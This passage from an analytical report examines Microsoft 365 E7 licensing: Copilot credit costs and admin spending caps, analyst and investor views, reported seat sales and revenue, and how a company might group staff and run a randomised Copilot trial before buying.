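Microsoft gave one example of real spending at its Ignite conference on 17 November. Althoff showed how he had prepared for a talk at a retail industry event. Copilot researched the subject, outlined the talk, made a presentation and a spreadsheet, and coded a 3D demonstration. Althoff also set up an Autopilot to keep everything current. The session used about 10,000 credits, and he summed it up as "Two hours of my time, a hundred dollars worth of tokens".

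Shelton calculated that if one employee in ten at a company with 6,000 Copilot seats had one such session a week, the credits would cost $3.12 million a year, compared with $2.16 million for the seats. The same company would pay about $7.1 million a year for 6,000 seats of E7, so the credits would add 44 per cent to that bill.

The arithmetic is right, but few employees need a 3D demonstration every week. Shelton describes most of Althoff's session as everyday work, and an employee who makes the outline, slides and spreadsheet with Copilot in Word, PowerPoint and Excel generally uses no credits. The bill can therefore depend as much on how an employee does a job as on which job it is. The $100 total doesn't show how much came from the everyday work and how much from the coding and the Autopilot.

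### How an administrator sets a cap

Directions on Microsoft (2026) advised companies in July to treat switching on Cowork as an operational decision that needs spending controls, and most of those controls are part of the billing setup that Cowork requires. According to Microsoft's *Managing AI experiences enabled by usage-based billing*, the process works as follows:

1. A global or billing administrator opens Copilot and then Cost Management in the Microsoft 365 admin center, and selects Get Started.
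2. The administrator chooses the Azure subscription that will pay for the credits.
3. The administrator sets a monthly limit for the whole policy, or chooses not to limit spending.
4. An optional second limit applies to each user.
5. The administrator chooses who gets an email when spending reaches a set level, and activates the policy.

The first policy covers everyone in the organisation unless the administrator changes it. Further policies can set separate limits, services and billing for particular groups. An employee who reaches a limit loses access to the paid services until the first of the next month, but can ask for more credits.

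The limit for each user is the more important of the two. Without it, a few people could use up the organisation's budget early in the month and leave everyone else without Cowork. The light user in the example would never reach a limit of 4,000 credits, while the regular user would reach it in the fourth week and the heavy user on the fourth working day. For 1,000 employees, that limit would cap the bill at $40,000 a month. A company could set a low limit for most employees and a higher one for those whose work justifies it.

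Administrators should also check a setting, on by default, that lets new agents and services use credits as Microsoft releases them. In late November, Niiranen counted 14 services that a policy could cover in his own organisation's settings, and asked who would be reckless enough to leave the option enabled. Turning it off gives administrators a little more work with each new service, but that seems worthwhile to know what the company is paying for.

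Some older services have a separate billing page. Microsoft warns that exceeding a budget there triggers emails but does not stop the spending. Companies that began paying for SharePoint agents or Copilot Chat by usage before Cowork's release may want to check which system their limits are in.

### Miller's warning and Microsoft's position

In a report last updated on 21 September, Miller told customers to watch for hidden charges with E7. He wrote that Microsoft increasingly uses a per-user price to make the sale and then adds pay-as-you-go charges that are often unclear. He thought E7 might gradually follow this pattern, and advised companies to wait until its full cost was clearer. He left open whether Microsoft would one day charge for agents' identities.

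Cowork's charges are no longer hidden, because Microsoft publishes the price of a credit, keeps the feature off by default and gives administrators a cap that works. Miller's warning still applies to what Microsoft may charge for next. According to Niiranen, the Copilot Credits Guide grew from 12 pages to 41 in just over five months, and from 4 sections on metered services to 14. Microsoft reserves the right to change the guide without notice, and describes what the Copilot licence "currently includes". A customer who signs a three-year contract for E7 at a fixed price per seat may still have to pay extra for new features.

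Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said on the October earnings call that the company wants customers to use the Copilot licence "to its fullest" and to "understand when the consumption meter is delivering value to them". Nadella said he did not want customers to buy too much of either. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reported both remarks, neither of which was a direct reply to Miller.

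This is sensible advice, but Microsoft earns more when customers incur usage charges, and it is making the paid options more visible. Copilot's model menu, for example, now shows employees every model, with the ones they can't use in grey. But employees who reach a limit in chat can always continue with Auto at no charge. Nadella said that 90 per cent of Copilot queries already used Auto, so most people may rarely have to choose a model.

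On the same call, Nadella said the number of Copilot customers actively using credits had grown by more than 75 per cent in the quarter to 30 September. Fast growth was likely because this was the first full quarter of billing for Cowork, and organisations from the Frontier program started paying on the first day of the quarter. Microsoft did not disclose the number of customers or their average spending, the figure a company would need to set its own budget.

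## What analysts said and how E7 has sold

Microsoft first disclosed how many paid Copilot seats it had sold on 28 January 2026, six weeks before it announced E7. It had sold 15 million seats among 450 million commercial subscribers. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*, calculated that share as 3.33 per cent, more than two years after Copilot went on sale.

Microsoft left out employees who used only Copilot Chat, the free assistant in its business subscriptions, and said there were "multiples more" of them. Microsoft had hoped the free version would show people why the paid one was worth buying, but it had persuaded few employers.

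Two of Foley's colleagues at Directions on Microsoft were pessimistic. Greg DeMichillie compared the 15 million with the roughly 35 million paying users, mostly consumers, that OpenAI had claimed the previous summer. He concluded that Office gave Microsoft little advantage in getting people to pay for AI. Jim Gaynor said Microsoft had a history of relying on suites and bundles like E7 until it won, but he doubted that its older products could still cover the cost of AI.

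### Licensing specialists and resellers

Firms such as Directions on Microsoft and SAMexpert advise customers on what to buy from Microsoft. They don't depend on commission from E7, so they are free to advise against it, but they also get more work when customers worry about overpaying.

Miller, at Directions, gave the best-known negative verdict, that E7 is "likely of very limited appeal to organizations at large". He argues that E3 contains tools nearly every office worker needs, and that E5 adds security and legal compliance, which a company usually wants across the whole organisation. E7 adds products for people who work heavily with Copilot and agents, or soon will, and most companies have far fewer of these people. He also argues that Copilot's slow sales could be a bad sign for the whole suite, because Copilot is the part of E7 with the widest use.

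The argument about tiers is persuasive. An employee who never uses an agent still needs a secure mailbox, but gets little from a licence to manage agents. The argument about Copilot's slow sales is weaker now, because those sales have since picked up a lot. Miller kept his verdict when he updated the report on 21 September, nearly two months after Microsoft announced that Copilot had passed 30 million seats.

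Before the launch, Miller's colleague Shelton (2026) argued in *Why Microsoft 365 E7 Is More Than Just a New Licensing Tier* that the focus on price missed the more important story. Shelton wrote that, if the early reports were right, E7 was not simply "E5 plus AI for more money".

Redress Compliance, which says its contract advisers work exclusively for buyers, thinks the 15 per cent discount is compelling only for an organisation that uses all four parts of E7. That is too strict, because at list price E7 costs slightly less than buying the parts separately for an E5 user who needs Copilot and either Agent 365 or the Entra Suite. The firm's *What Is Microsoft 365 E7?* also lists Defender, Intune and Purview features "beyond the E5 baseline", but Microsoft's licensing table does not support that claim.

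Resellers describe a much larger market for E7. TrustedTech's *Microsoft 365 E7 Everything You Need to Know About the Frontier Suite* calls it "The New Gold Standard" and recommends it to any organisation that wants more from AI, "not just early adopters". Insight's *Introducing the NEW Microsoft E7 Fronteir Suite* promises that the bundle will turn AI from a pilot project into a basic part of daily work.

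Both firms sell the licence, and since October Microsoft has paid its partners extra for adding customers and seats. Resellers are often the best public source for prices and promotion dates, but their opinion on how many employees need E7 deserves much less weight than Miller's.

### Gartner, Forrester, IDC and Futurum

Gartner published two short reports on 9 March, the day of the announcement. One, *Microsoft Agent 365 a Promising Work in Progress* (Goss, Martí and Wilson, 2026), advised companies to evaluate Agent 365 closely but put off buying licences until its features matured.

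TechTarget's *Microsoft 365 E7 adds AI governance; prices draw critiques* quotes Gartner as finding that many features were unfinished or repeated figures available in other Microsoft dashboards. Agent 365 could flag a risky agent, but an administrator then had to deal with it by hand, which would not work for a company with thousands of agents. Agents created before Entra could register them could not be given an identity afterwards, so a company would have to rebuild them or leave them unmanaged. Gartner also expected some other suppliers to refuse to let Microsoft handle their agents' security.

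The other report covered the price of E7, including the 13.2 per cent discount, which Gartner thought too small for such a large bundle. According to Office Watch, Gartner expected companies to find the value of E7 questionable for most knowledge workers "today", and advised against upgrading just to get Agent 365.

Microsoft did not answer these criticisms directly. Its press team told TechTarget that Gartner planned to reassess the product as it developed. That was a fair reply, because the report came out almost eight weeks before Agent 365 went on sale.

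Microsoft has since dealt with part of the list. By August, an Agent 365 licence included automatic rules for expiring or blocking agents, and in November Microsoft was giving Entra identities to agents on 11 other platforms. Gartner had also suggested "guardian agents", which watch other agents and step in when something goes wrong. Microsoft introduced these in October while expanding an AI security system called Perception, according to its *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). In July, Microsoft had said it expected to charge for Perception by usage, so E7 customers may have to pay extra for the automation that Gartner found missing.

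Matthew Flug of IDC disagreed with Gartner about guardian agents, which monitor or correct other agents. He told TechTarget that using them greatly increases the risk, and that the platforms companies use to build agents should handle control before anyone deploys an agent. He was criticising a general approach to agents rather than E7.

Forrester's analysts were more positive about the products. Will McKeon-White called the new Agent 365 features "a smart enhancement" that companies building agents with Copilot badly needed. But he found the price "a bit much" and would want E7 to include all potential spending on credits before buying it for everyone. E7 did not cover all of that spending under Microsoft's later usage charges.

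His colleague JP Gownder, quoted in *Microsoft Launches $99 M365 E7 Tier and Agent 365* (Law, 2026), thought Copilot Cowork marked a strategic shift away from relying on OpenAI alone. He also saw it as an admission that Microsoft's existing Copilot agents had struggled to take meaningful action, and thought connecting Cowork to a company's documents and workflows could make such agents far more useful. Law was more sceptical about Agent 365, noting that Microsoft had spent a year encouraging customers to build agents and was now selling them the tools to control those agents.

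The research firm Futurum made the fullest case for the bundle. In *Can Microsoft's Frontier Suite Deliver AI Excellence at Scale?*, Kirkpatrick and Montenegro (2026) described E7 as Microsoft's bet that companies would give up some flexibility for a single supplier that seemed simpler and safer. They cited Futurum's estimate that 60 per cent of AI projects never get past the pilot stage because the return is unclear. In a 2025 survey by the firm, 79 per cent of chief information officers named data security and privacy as major concerns about AI. Kirkpatrick and Montenegro thought such findings supported another Microsoft bet, that buyers would care more about control over agents than about slightly better models.

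The analysts also cautioned that companies that use several clouds or prefer specialist products might see E7 as a trap. In another Futurum survey, only about 9 per cent of companies put AI agents among their three main criteria for choosing a supplier. That survey dates from the first half of 2025, a long time ago in this market. Futurum discloses that it works with many technology companies, including those in the article.

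Their most useful evidence was about pricing. Futurum asked enterprise software buyers which pricing model they used and which they would prefer in future:

| Pricing model | In use now | Preferred in future |
|---|---|---|
| By consumption | 34% | 30% |
| Fixed price | 21% | 22% |
| By outcome | 19% | 22% |
| Per user per month | 17% | 20% |

Kirkpatrick and Montenegro expected these preferences to push Microsoft towards usage-based or mixed pricing, particularly for Agent 365. Microsoft did move that way, and by July it was charging for Cowork by usage, but it still prices Agent 365 per user. The survey also supports usage charges less than it seems to, because only 30 per cent of buyers preferred them, and even those buyers may not want to pay both per user and by usage for the same product.

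### Stock-market analysts

Analysts who follow Microsoft's shares want to know how much more the company can earn from each customer. On Microsoft's July earnings call, Adam Wood of Morgan Stanley asked whether customers had moved beyond piloting Copilot, and which of extra seats, upgrades to E7 and usage charges would bring in the most money.

Nadella did not rank the three. Hood said growth in revenue per user had so far come partly from E5 and Copilot, and that Microsoft would see "a little bit more from E7". She thought the value was in Agent 365 in particular, because every company would need to see and control its AI spending.

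Hood praised the part of E7 that Gartner and Miller trusted least. She may be right about what customers will need, but the Agent 365 feature that analyses agent costs was still in the Frontier program in late November.

Usage charges had sharply increased revenue from GitHub Copilot, and in October Brad Reback of Stifel asked whether they would do the same in Microsoft 365 as quickly and with as little sales effort. Hood expected it to take longer outside coding. Investors would like those charges to grow fast, whereas McKeon-White wanted them included in the $99 price.

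None of these analysts said whether E7 is worth its price. Their questions are still useful to customers because Microsoft answered by explaining where it expects its revenue to come from.

### How many seats Microsoft has sold

Microsoft has released sales figures in round numbers, and only on its quarterly calls.

| Date of call | Paid Copilot seats | E7 customers | E7 seats |
|---|---|---|---|
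| 28 January 2026 | 15 million | Not yet announced | None |
| 29 April 2026 | Over 20 million | Not yet on sale | None |
| 29 July 2026 | Over 30 million | Hundreds of enterprises | Millions |
| 28 October 2026 | No new total | Thousands | Millions |

The July figures are hard to reconcile with very limited appeal. In two months, fewer than a thousand enterprises had bought at least two million seats, an average of more than 2,000 each. The accountancy and consulting firm EY alone deployed E7 to 400,000 employees, although Miller had advised most organisations to start with a small group of heavy AI users.

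Nadella called EY "our largest win to date". He must have meant the largest for E7, since Microsoft (2026) had reported in April that Accenture had more than 740,000 Copilot seats. At list price, EY's seats would cost $475 million a year, but customers that large normally negotiate big discounts, and Microsoft did not disclose what EY pays. Because EY advises other companies on technology, it also has a reason to adopt new tools widely, which a manufacturer or a hospital might not have.

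EY would account for 20 per cent of the E7 seats Microsoft had sold by July if the total were two million, and 8 per cent if it were five million.

E7 is still a small part of Microsoft's business. *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) puts paid Microsoft 365 seats at 470 million. Two million E7 seats would be 0.4 per cent of that, and nine million would be just under 2 per cent. So Miller could be right that E7 does not suit most organisations, although some large customers have bought far more than he recommended.

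By October, E7 customers included the fund manager BlackRock, the payments company Fiserv, the travel technology company Amadeus, the optics maker Zeiss and the health department of New South Wales. Microsoft did not say how many seats any of them bought, so some may have bought E7 for only a small part of their staff.

The rise from hundreds of customers to thousands is less impressive than it sounds, because Nadella counted "enterprise customers" in July but "customers" in October. The second count could include much smaller organisations, as the published promotions started at 10 seats. Microsoft described the seat total as "millions" both times, so sales may have grown a great deal or hardly at all.

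Discounts and sales pressure also make it difficult to judge demand at $99. The published promotions took up to 15 per cent off until the end of September. Miller noted that E7 launched just before the end of Microsoft's financial year on 30 June and the July price increases, and he expected salespeople to push it hard. They still have an incentive to do so, because this year's sales quotas reward staff who move customers to E5, E7 and Copilot, according to Kelley (2026) in *Reports of the EA's Death Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*.

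Microsoft has also not disclosed how many people with an E7 licence use what it adds to E5. In July it reported that some customers now get more than 80 per cent of their users active on Copilot within days of deployment, which took months a year earlier. This is encouraging, but Microsoft counts anyone who uses Copilot once a month as active, and did not say how many customers pass 80 per cent. In October Nadella said daily users of a Copilot application that serves both consumers and companies had risen nearly 50 per cent in a quarter, but he gave no starting number. Neither figure separates E7 from other Copilot licences.

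### Whether the bundle sold more Copilot

Foley said the commercial reason for E7 was to get more customers to pay for Copilot. Paid Copilot seats doubled in the six months after January, but much of that growth came too early for E7 to have caused it.

Copilot gained more than five million seats between the January and April calls, before E7 went on sale. Microsoft called this Copilot's fastest growth since launch, with 250 per cent more new seats than a year earlier. Bayer, Johnson & Johnson, Mercedes and Roche had each committed to at least 90,000 seats.

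Growth then doubled again, to about ten million new seats in the quarter when E7 went on sale. E7 probably contributed. A company that wanted E5 and Copilot could get both under the E7 promotion for less than their combined list price, and every employee who moved from plain E5 to E7 gained a Copilot licence. But Microsoft was also discounting Copilot when sold separately, it released Cowork to all customers in June, and sales teams were trying to meet their annual targets.

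Many large organisations also appear to have chosen Copilot without the rest of the suite. In July Microsoft named 13 Copilot customers separately from its remarks on E7:

- NHS England was rolling out Copilot to 505,000 staff.
- KPMG was extending it across a workforce of more than 276,000.
- HSBC had committed to 200,000 seats.
- Ten others, including Boeing, Procter & Gamble and Wells Fargo, had each bought 60,000 or more.

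These total about 1.6 million seats, although some were commitments that Microsoft may not have counted yet. Microsoft didn't specify which licence each customer bought, so a few could have come through E7.

DeMichillie's view that Office gives Microsoft little advantage now looks too pessimistic. Copilot had reached 30 million seats, about 6 per cent of Microsoft's commercial subscribers and nearly twice the January share. But most subscribers still had not bought it, and heavy discounting makes it hard to tell how many customers chose it for the product rather than the price.

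In October, Tal Liani of Bank of America asked whether Microsoft had given a new Copilot total. Hood confirmed that it had not and said the company had instead talked about momentum in revenue and usage. The number of seats probably rose again, since Copilot revenue was growing faster than in the previous quarter and Volkswagen had just announced plans to deploy Copilot to more than 330,000 employees. But outsiders can't tell whether the spring's record pace continued after the financial year ended.

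### Why E7 and Copilot seats cannot be added together

Each E7 licence includes Copilot, but Microsoft has not said whether its total of over 30 million Copilot seats includes those in E7.

Take a company with 10,000 employees on E5, of whom 4,000 also have Copilot. It moves all 10,000 to E7.

| | If the Copilot total includes E7 | If it counts only separate Copilot licences |
|---|---|---|
| Change in E7 seats | Up 10,000 | Up 10,000 |
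| Change in Copilot seats | Up 6,000 | Down 4,000 |
| E7 and Copilot seats added together afterwards | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Employees with Copilot | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Adding the totals gives the right answer only under the second method. Under the first, it counts every employee twice.

Microsoft probably includes the millions of E7 seats in its figure of 30 million, because E7 users have the full Copilot licence and leaving them out would lower its most closely watched number. If so, over 30 million people had a paid Copilot licence in July. If Microsoft leaves E7 out, the total was several million higher.

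The example also shows why E7 sales are a poor measure of new demand for Copilot. The company bought 10,000 E7 seats, but only 6,000 employees gained Copilot. If all 10,000 had already had Copilot, the same sale would have added no Copilot users. Measuring the bundle's effect on Copilot would require Microsoft to disclose how many E7 users had no Copilot licence before.

### What E7 has added to revenue

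Microsoft does not report revenue from E7. The closest published figure is the growth of Microsoft 365 commercial cloud, which covers business subscriptions of every tier. Microsoft also comments on revenue per user, the average amount it earns from each paid seat.

| Quarter ending | Revenue growth | Growth without currency effects | Growth in paid seats | What Microsoft credited for higher revenue per user |
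|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 19% | 15% | 6% | E5 and Copilot |
| June 2026 | 14% | 14% | 6% | Copilot, E5 and "early traction in E7" |
| September 2026 | 17% | 18% | 5% | Copilot, E5, E7 and usage charges, mainly for GitHub Copilot |

The June figure understates growth because Microsoft had recognised some revenue unusually early a year before. Adjusting for that brings growth to 16 per cent. The same adjustment raises the September figure by one point, to 18 per cent, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* press release.

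E7 can't have contributed much revenue by June. If Microsoft had sold two million seats on the first day, all at list price to E5 customers without add-ons, the extra revenue for May and June would have been $168 million. The division that then included Microsoft 365, LinkedIn and the Dynamics business applications took in $37.8 billion that quarter, about $4.6 billion more than a year earlier. E7 would have supplied less than 4 per cent of that increase, or about 9 per cent with five million seats. Customers who got discounts, signed later or already paid for Copilot would have added less.

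The 17 per cent growth for the September quarter is not clear evidence that E7 raised growth either. According to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4*, growth was also 17 per cent in the same quarter of 2025, before E7 existed. Excluding currency effects, growth rose from 15 to 18 per cent, but Microsoft changed what it counts between the two quarters.

In September, Microsoft took GitHub and Security Copilot out of its Azure figures, as The Next Web's *Microsoft finally puts a dollar figure on Azure* (2026) reported. In July, Hood had credited GitHub Copilot with helping Azure's results, but in October she credited it with helping Microsoft 365 commercial cloud beat expectations. The Microsoft 365 figure, which investors use to follow office software, now includes GitHub Copilot, a fast-growing programming tool that does not come with E7.

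Microsoft also merged its reporting for office software and Azure into one segment, according to Techzine's *Microsoft will start disclosing Azure revenue*. Outsiders can no longer see the profit on office software separately, so it is harder to tell whether Copilot's running costs are using up the extra revenue. In the June quarter, the last under the old reporting, the productivity division's gross margin fell slightly as people used Copilot more.

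The July price increase also makes it harder to judge E7 sales from revenue per user. E3 and E5 customers who renewed during the September quarter began paying $3 more per user, which raises that figure whether or not anyone buys E7.

Hood also said in October that sales of E3 and standalone products had fallen short, which she blamed on sales execution. Growth in paid seats slowed from 6 to 5 per cent, partly for the same reason. Hood did not name the standalone products, but they can't have included the new standalone Copilot licence, which Microsoft announced after the quarter ended.

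One explanation, suggested by Kelley's report on quotas, is that salespeople rewarded for selling E5, E7 and Copilot have less reason to spend time on E3. Hood came close to saying this when she described Microsoft as still working out how to balance its traditional licences with E7, Copilot and usage-based products. Microsoft's figures can't rule out the possibility that some customers simply wanted fewer basic licences.

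At list price, moving one employee from E5 to E7 brings Microsoft an extra $39 a month, the same as a new E3 seat. The upgrade is often easier to sell because the customer already has a contract, but it costs Microsoft more to deliver when the employee uses Copilot heavily. One percentage point of growth in paid seats is roughly 4.5 million seats, which could be more than all the E7 licences sold so far. If E3 sales stayed weak, the lost revenue could offset much of what E7 brings in.

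Microsoft expects E3 sales to improve somewhat and Microsoft 365 commercial cloud to grow by about 19 per cent, excluding currency effects, in the quarter to 31 December. That will be the first full quarter since the published E7 promotions ended. A firm E7 seat total for that quarter would be the best evidence yet of how many customers will pay close to $99.

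## Deciding who should get E7 and negotiating the purchase

Before a company talks to Microsoft about price, it has to work out from its own records how many of its employees need E7, because it can't learn this from Microsoft's sales totals. It should check that it can buy E7 at all, count its licences and measure how much people use them, list its agents, group its staff by need and run a trial. If it negotiates first, the discussion will start from Microsoft's estimate of the company's needs.

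### Government and education buyers

US government bodies need a separate version, G7, which Microsoft announced on 15 September (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft to Deliver M365 G7 for Government Users on Oct. 1*) and began selling on 1 October. So far it is available only in the Government Community Cloud (GCC), the least restricted of Microsoft's government environments. Miller (2026) wrote in *Microsoft 365 G7 Is Here. Mostly. Sort Of* on 14 October that federal customers in the stricter GCC High environment and the Department of Defense would have to wait. Microsoft had told them to expect it in the autumn.

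Many E7 features will reach G7, the government version, only later, and Miller noted on 21 September that Microsoft had published neither a list of the missing features nor a price. Government suites have had this problem for years, and Miller (2023), in *Microsoft 365 Government*, warned that missing features can make the suites worth much less to some organisations. A government buyer should get a written list of what works in its own environment and check it especially for Copilot features that depend on Claude, because Microsoft does not offer Claude in its government clouds.

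Agencies that can't buy G7 yet can still buy Copilot, which reached GCC in December 2024, the Department of Defense in August 2025 and GCC High in December 2025. Licensing School's *Microsoft 365 Copilot is now available in GCC-High* says federal agencies in GCC High that bought through OneGov, a government-wide agreement, could get Copilot free for up to 12 months for users on G5, the government version of E5. An agency still in its free period has less reason to hurry.

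The position is less clear for schools and universities. In September Microsoft had given no date for the education version, A7, but its licensing table listed A7 by November. Microsoft is also changing its education licences over the next couple of years. Foley (2026) reported in *Microsoft Shakes Up Its M365 Education Portfolio* that prices for the existing A3 and A5 tiers will change little, while Microsoft raises education prices in other ways. Before signing a multi-year agreement, a university should ask whether it can order A7 now and how the changes affect its other licences.

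### Counting licences, Copilot use and agents

*Understanding M365 E7* (Shelton, 2026) advises companies to check which E5 features they use, how far their Copilot rollout has progressed, and how many employees would benefit from E7 today rather than in 12 to 18 months. It also advises them to note when contracts with other suppliers end. If a company has paid for a VPN until 2028, the Entra Suite can't save it the cost of that VPN before then.

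Copilot use is easy to overestimate. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, about half of whom received Copilot. More than 90 per cent of those with a licence used it at least once in six months, but on average they used it in only 41 per cent of weeks. Firm averages ranged from 6.3 to 75 per cent. The study ran in 2023 and 2024, and people probably use the current product more. Even so, a company that counts everyone who opened Copilot last month will find far more "users" than one that counts people who used it in at least half of the past 26 weeks. The second count is a better guide to who needs a paid licence.

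The registry and usage reports in the admin center are a good start for listing agents. The company should add any that run outside Microsoft's products, and record who is responsible for each agent, whose permissions it uses and how many people rely on it. These details determine who needs an Agent 365 licence.

### Grouping staff by need

Kelley (2026), in *Microsoft’s Multiple Equivalent Offer (MEO)*, recommends sorting employees into groups a year before responding to a renewal offer. Kelley's examples include heavy users, office workers, frontline staff, developers and contractors. Job titles are a reasonable first guess, but the records from the count are better evidence:

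| What the records show | Likely licence |
|---|---|
| Little Copilot use, no responsibility for agents | Current plan, E3 or E5 |
| Regular Copilot use, no need for Agent 365 or the Entra Suite | Current plan with Copilot |
| Responsible for agents, little Copilot use | E5 with Agent 365 |
| Regular Copilot use, and a need for Agent 365 or the Entra Suite | Usually E7 |

Frontline staff need a separate calculation because Microsoft has a cheaper plan for them, F3. However, Kelley warns that the security and compliance add-ons bring F3 to about $22 a month, and suggests considering Google for some of these workers.

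Take a company with 5,000 employees on E5, of whom 1,000 use Copilot heavily. At the list prices in force since July 2026, and before any usage charges, its main options are:

| Option | Cost per month | Extra cost per year over the first option |
|---|---|---|
| E5 for all 5,000, with Copilot for 1,000 | $330,000 | None |
| E7 for 1,000, E5 for 4,000 | $339,000 | $108,000 |
| E7 for all 5,000 | $495,000 | $1.98 million |

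With the second option, the 1,000 heavy users also get Agent 365 and the Entra Suite. That is good value if most of them need at least one of the two. If only 200 do, the company can give E7 to them and leave the other 800 on E5 with Copilot. This brings the total to $331,800 a month, $7,200 less than moving all 1,000 to E7.

The third option adds Copilot, Agent 365 and the Entra Suite for the remaining 4,000 employees at $39 each, most of which is for Copilot. E5 with Copilot for everyone would cost $450,000 a month, so the company should first ask whether the 4,000 would use Copilot enough to justify its price, and then whether Agent 365 and the Entra Suite are worth another $45,000 a month.

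Needing the Entra Suite alone does not justify buying E7 for everyone. If the company wants to replace its VPN across the whole workforce, it can buy E7 for the 1,000 and add the Entra Suite to E5 for the other 4,000. At the suite's $12 list price, this mix costs $387,000 a month, $108,000 less than E7 for all.

### What Copilot trials have found

The best-known figure for time saved comes from an NHS trial of Copilot with more than 30,000 workers in 90 organisations. The UK government announced in October 2025 that Copilot could save staff an average of 43 minutes a day (*Major NHS AI trial delivers unprecedented time and cost savings*). Participants estimated their own savings, as Digital Health noted (*Major NHS trial of AI-powered productivity tool delivers cost savings*, 2025). Nadella left that detail out in July 2026, when he told investors that the trial "showed it saved employees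 an average of 43 minutes per day".

The government's other figures are hard to reconcile with 43 minutes. It projected that a full rollout would save up to 400,000 hours a month, and based its estimate of financial savings on 100,000 users. If the hours projection assumes the same number of users, each would save four hours a month, or about 12 minutes per working day. The projection includes 83,333 hours a month saved on note-taking in about one million online meetings. That is exactly five minutes per meeting, so this part of the projection looks as if it was calculated from an assumption.

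Other British government trials produced lower figures. The UK government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* gave licences to 20,000 civil servants, who reported saving 26 minutes a day on average, but it had no formal comparison group. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared survey responses from 1,716 staff with Copilot and 2,535 without it. After adjusting for differences in job, background and enthusiasm for AI, the researchers estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. However, the staff with Copilot had volunteered or been nominated for licences, the department had no measurements from before the trial, and both groups reported their own results.

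Dillon and colleagues avoided most of these problems. They gave Copilot to randomly chosen workers and measured behaviour using activity data from Microsoft's products. People with a licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than the comparison group, or about 16 minutes per working day. That average includes people who barely used Copilot, so it is the right figure for a company that plans to license everyone. For people who used Copilot in more than half of the weeks, the estimated saving was 3.6 hours, which is more relevant to a company that licenses only regular users. Time spent in meetings did not change significantly.

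Three of the four authors worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft's marketing team recruited the firms. The random assignment still makes this much stronger evidence than the NHS figure. The study's main limitation is that activity data measure how long people spent on email, not how much useful work they did with the time they saved.

The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) found no evidence that the time Copilot saved made staff more productive. The department issued 1,000 licences and asked the holders to keep a diary for a week. The 32 per cent who responded recorded small time savings on most tasks, especially written ones. Colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement, although the department interviewed only six of them.

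| Trial | Comparison group | How researchers measured time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS | None described in the announcement | Participants' estimates | 43 minutes a day |
| Cross-government | None | Participants' estimates | 26 minutes a day |
| Work and Pensions | Staff without Copilot, not random | Participants' estimates, adjusted | 19 minutes a day |
| 66 large firms | Random | Activity data | 16 minutes a day on email |
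| Business and Trade | A few interviews and observed tasks | Diaries and observation | Small savings on most tasks |

The studies with stronger comparisons give smaller estimates. The trials covered different jobs and tasks, so this doesn't prove that NHS staff overestimated their savings, but a company should not assume a 43-minute saving in its own budget.

Satisfaction is an even weaker guide. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) surveyed engineers about a related product, GitHub Copilot, and found that 86 per cent were satisfied with it, yet about 60 per cent reported saving less than an hour a week. *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026) surveyed scientific and administrative staff twice about Microsoft 365 Copilot, and both groups rated it useful each time. These ratings help explain why people want to keep their licences and can show which tasks to test, but they can't establish how many hours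 an employer gets back.

The British trials and the 66-firm study tested Copilot before Wave 3 and Cowork, so their results may understate what it can do now. Their results also don't cover Agent 365 or the Entra Suite.

### Running a trial

The company in the example knows that 1,000 people use Copilot heavily, but it needs to learn whether the other 4,000 would benefit. It could pick 40 teams of about ten people from that group, give Copilot to 20 of them at random, and compare them with the other 20. Giving Copilot to whole teams would also let the company test its effect on meetings and shared documents, where one person with Copilot may change little.

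The trial should last about six months, because a four-week trial would mostly measure use driven by initial curiosity. In the 66-firm study, 55 per cent of licence holders used Copilot when they first got it, but only about 37 per cent did in a typical week of the last two months.

Emails, summaries of meetings and reports, and first drafts are sensible tasks for the trial, since written work did best in the Business and Trade pilot. The company should also include presentations and scheduling. Staff in the pilot were less satisfied with Copilot for both, and scheduling took them longer with it, but Microsoft has changed these features a lot since 2024. The company should include Cowork tasks only if it intends to pay for them later, and it should add the credits they use to the cost.

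Both groups should do the same few tasks before the trial and again near the end. Someone should time the tasks, and reviewers who don't know who had Copilot should mark the results. This takes more effort than a survey, but testing 50 people from each group would be enough to check whether the survey answers are believable.

The time saved has to be calculated after subtracting all the time the employee spends getting a usable result. If a report takes an hour by hand, and an employee spends 10 minutes instructing Copilot and 25 minutes checking and correcting the draft, the saving is 25 minutes. If the employee spends 15 minutes on a draft and throws it away, the loss is 15 minutes. The Department for Business and Trade counted unused output this way. It also counted as a loss any task that people did only because they had Copilot. This second rule is a little harsh, since a summary of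 a missed meeting may be useful, but it prevents a company from treating extra work as a saving.

The company should decide before the trial what result would stop the rollout. Suppose an hour of an employee's time costs $50. The extra $39 for E7 pays for itself if the employee saves 47 minutes a month, which sounds easy. But people don't turn every saved minute into useful work. If the company counts only a quarter of the saved time, the employee has to save about three hours a month, or nine minutes per working day. On those assumptions, the company should not license all 4,000 if:

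- the teams with Copilot save less than nine minutes a day compared with the others, or the difference is too uncertain to tell;
- most people have stopped using it regularly by the last two months;
- reviewers find more serious errors in work done with Copilot.

In the second case, the company can still buy licences for the people who kept using it.

The average email saving in the 66-firm study would pass the nine-minute test, so a broad Copilot rollout is reasonable to try, at least for office staff who, like those in the study, use Microsoft's applications heavily. A good result would justify Copilot, but to justify E7 for the same people, the company also needs a use for Agent 365 or the Entra Suite. It could test Agent 365 with a small group by counting how many unknown or ownerless agents the group finds and checking whether the controls stop a test agent from reaching files it should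 not have access to.

### Starting small or licensing everyone

Miller would start with power users, IT staff and people who already work closely with agents. He thinks buying many seats quickly without a plan for using them is financially risky, even at a discount.

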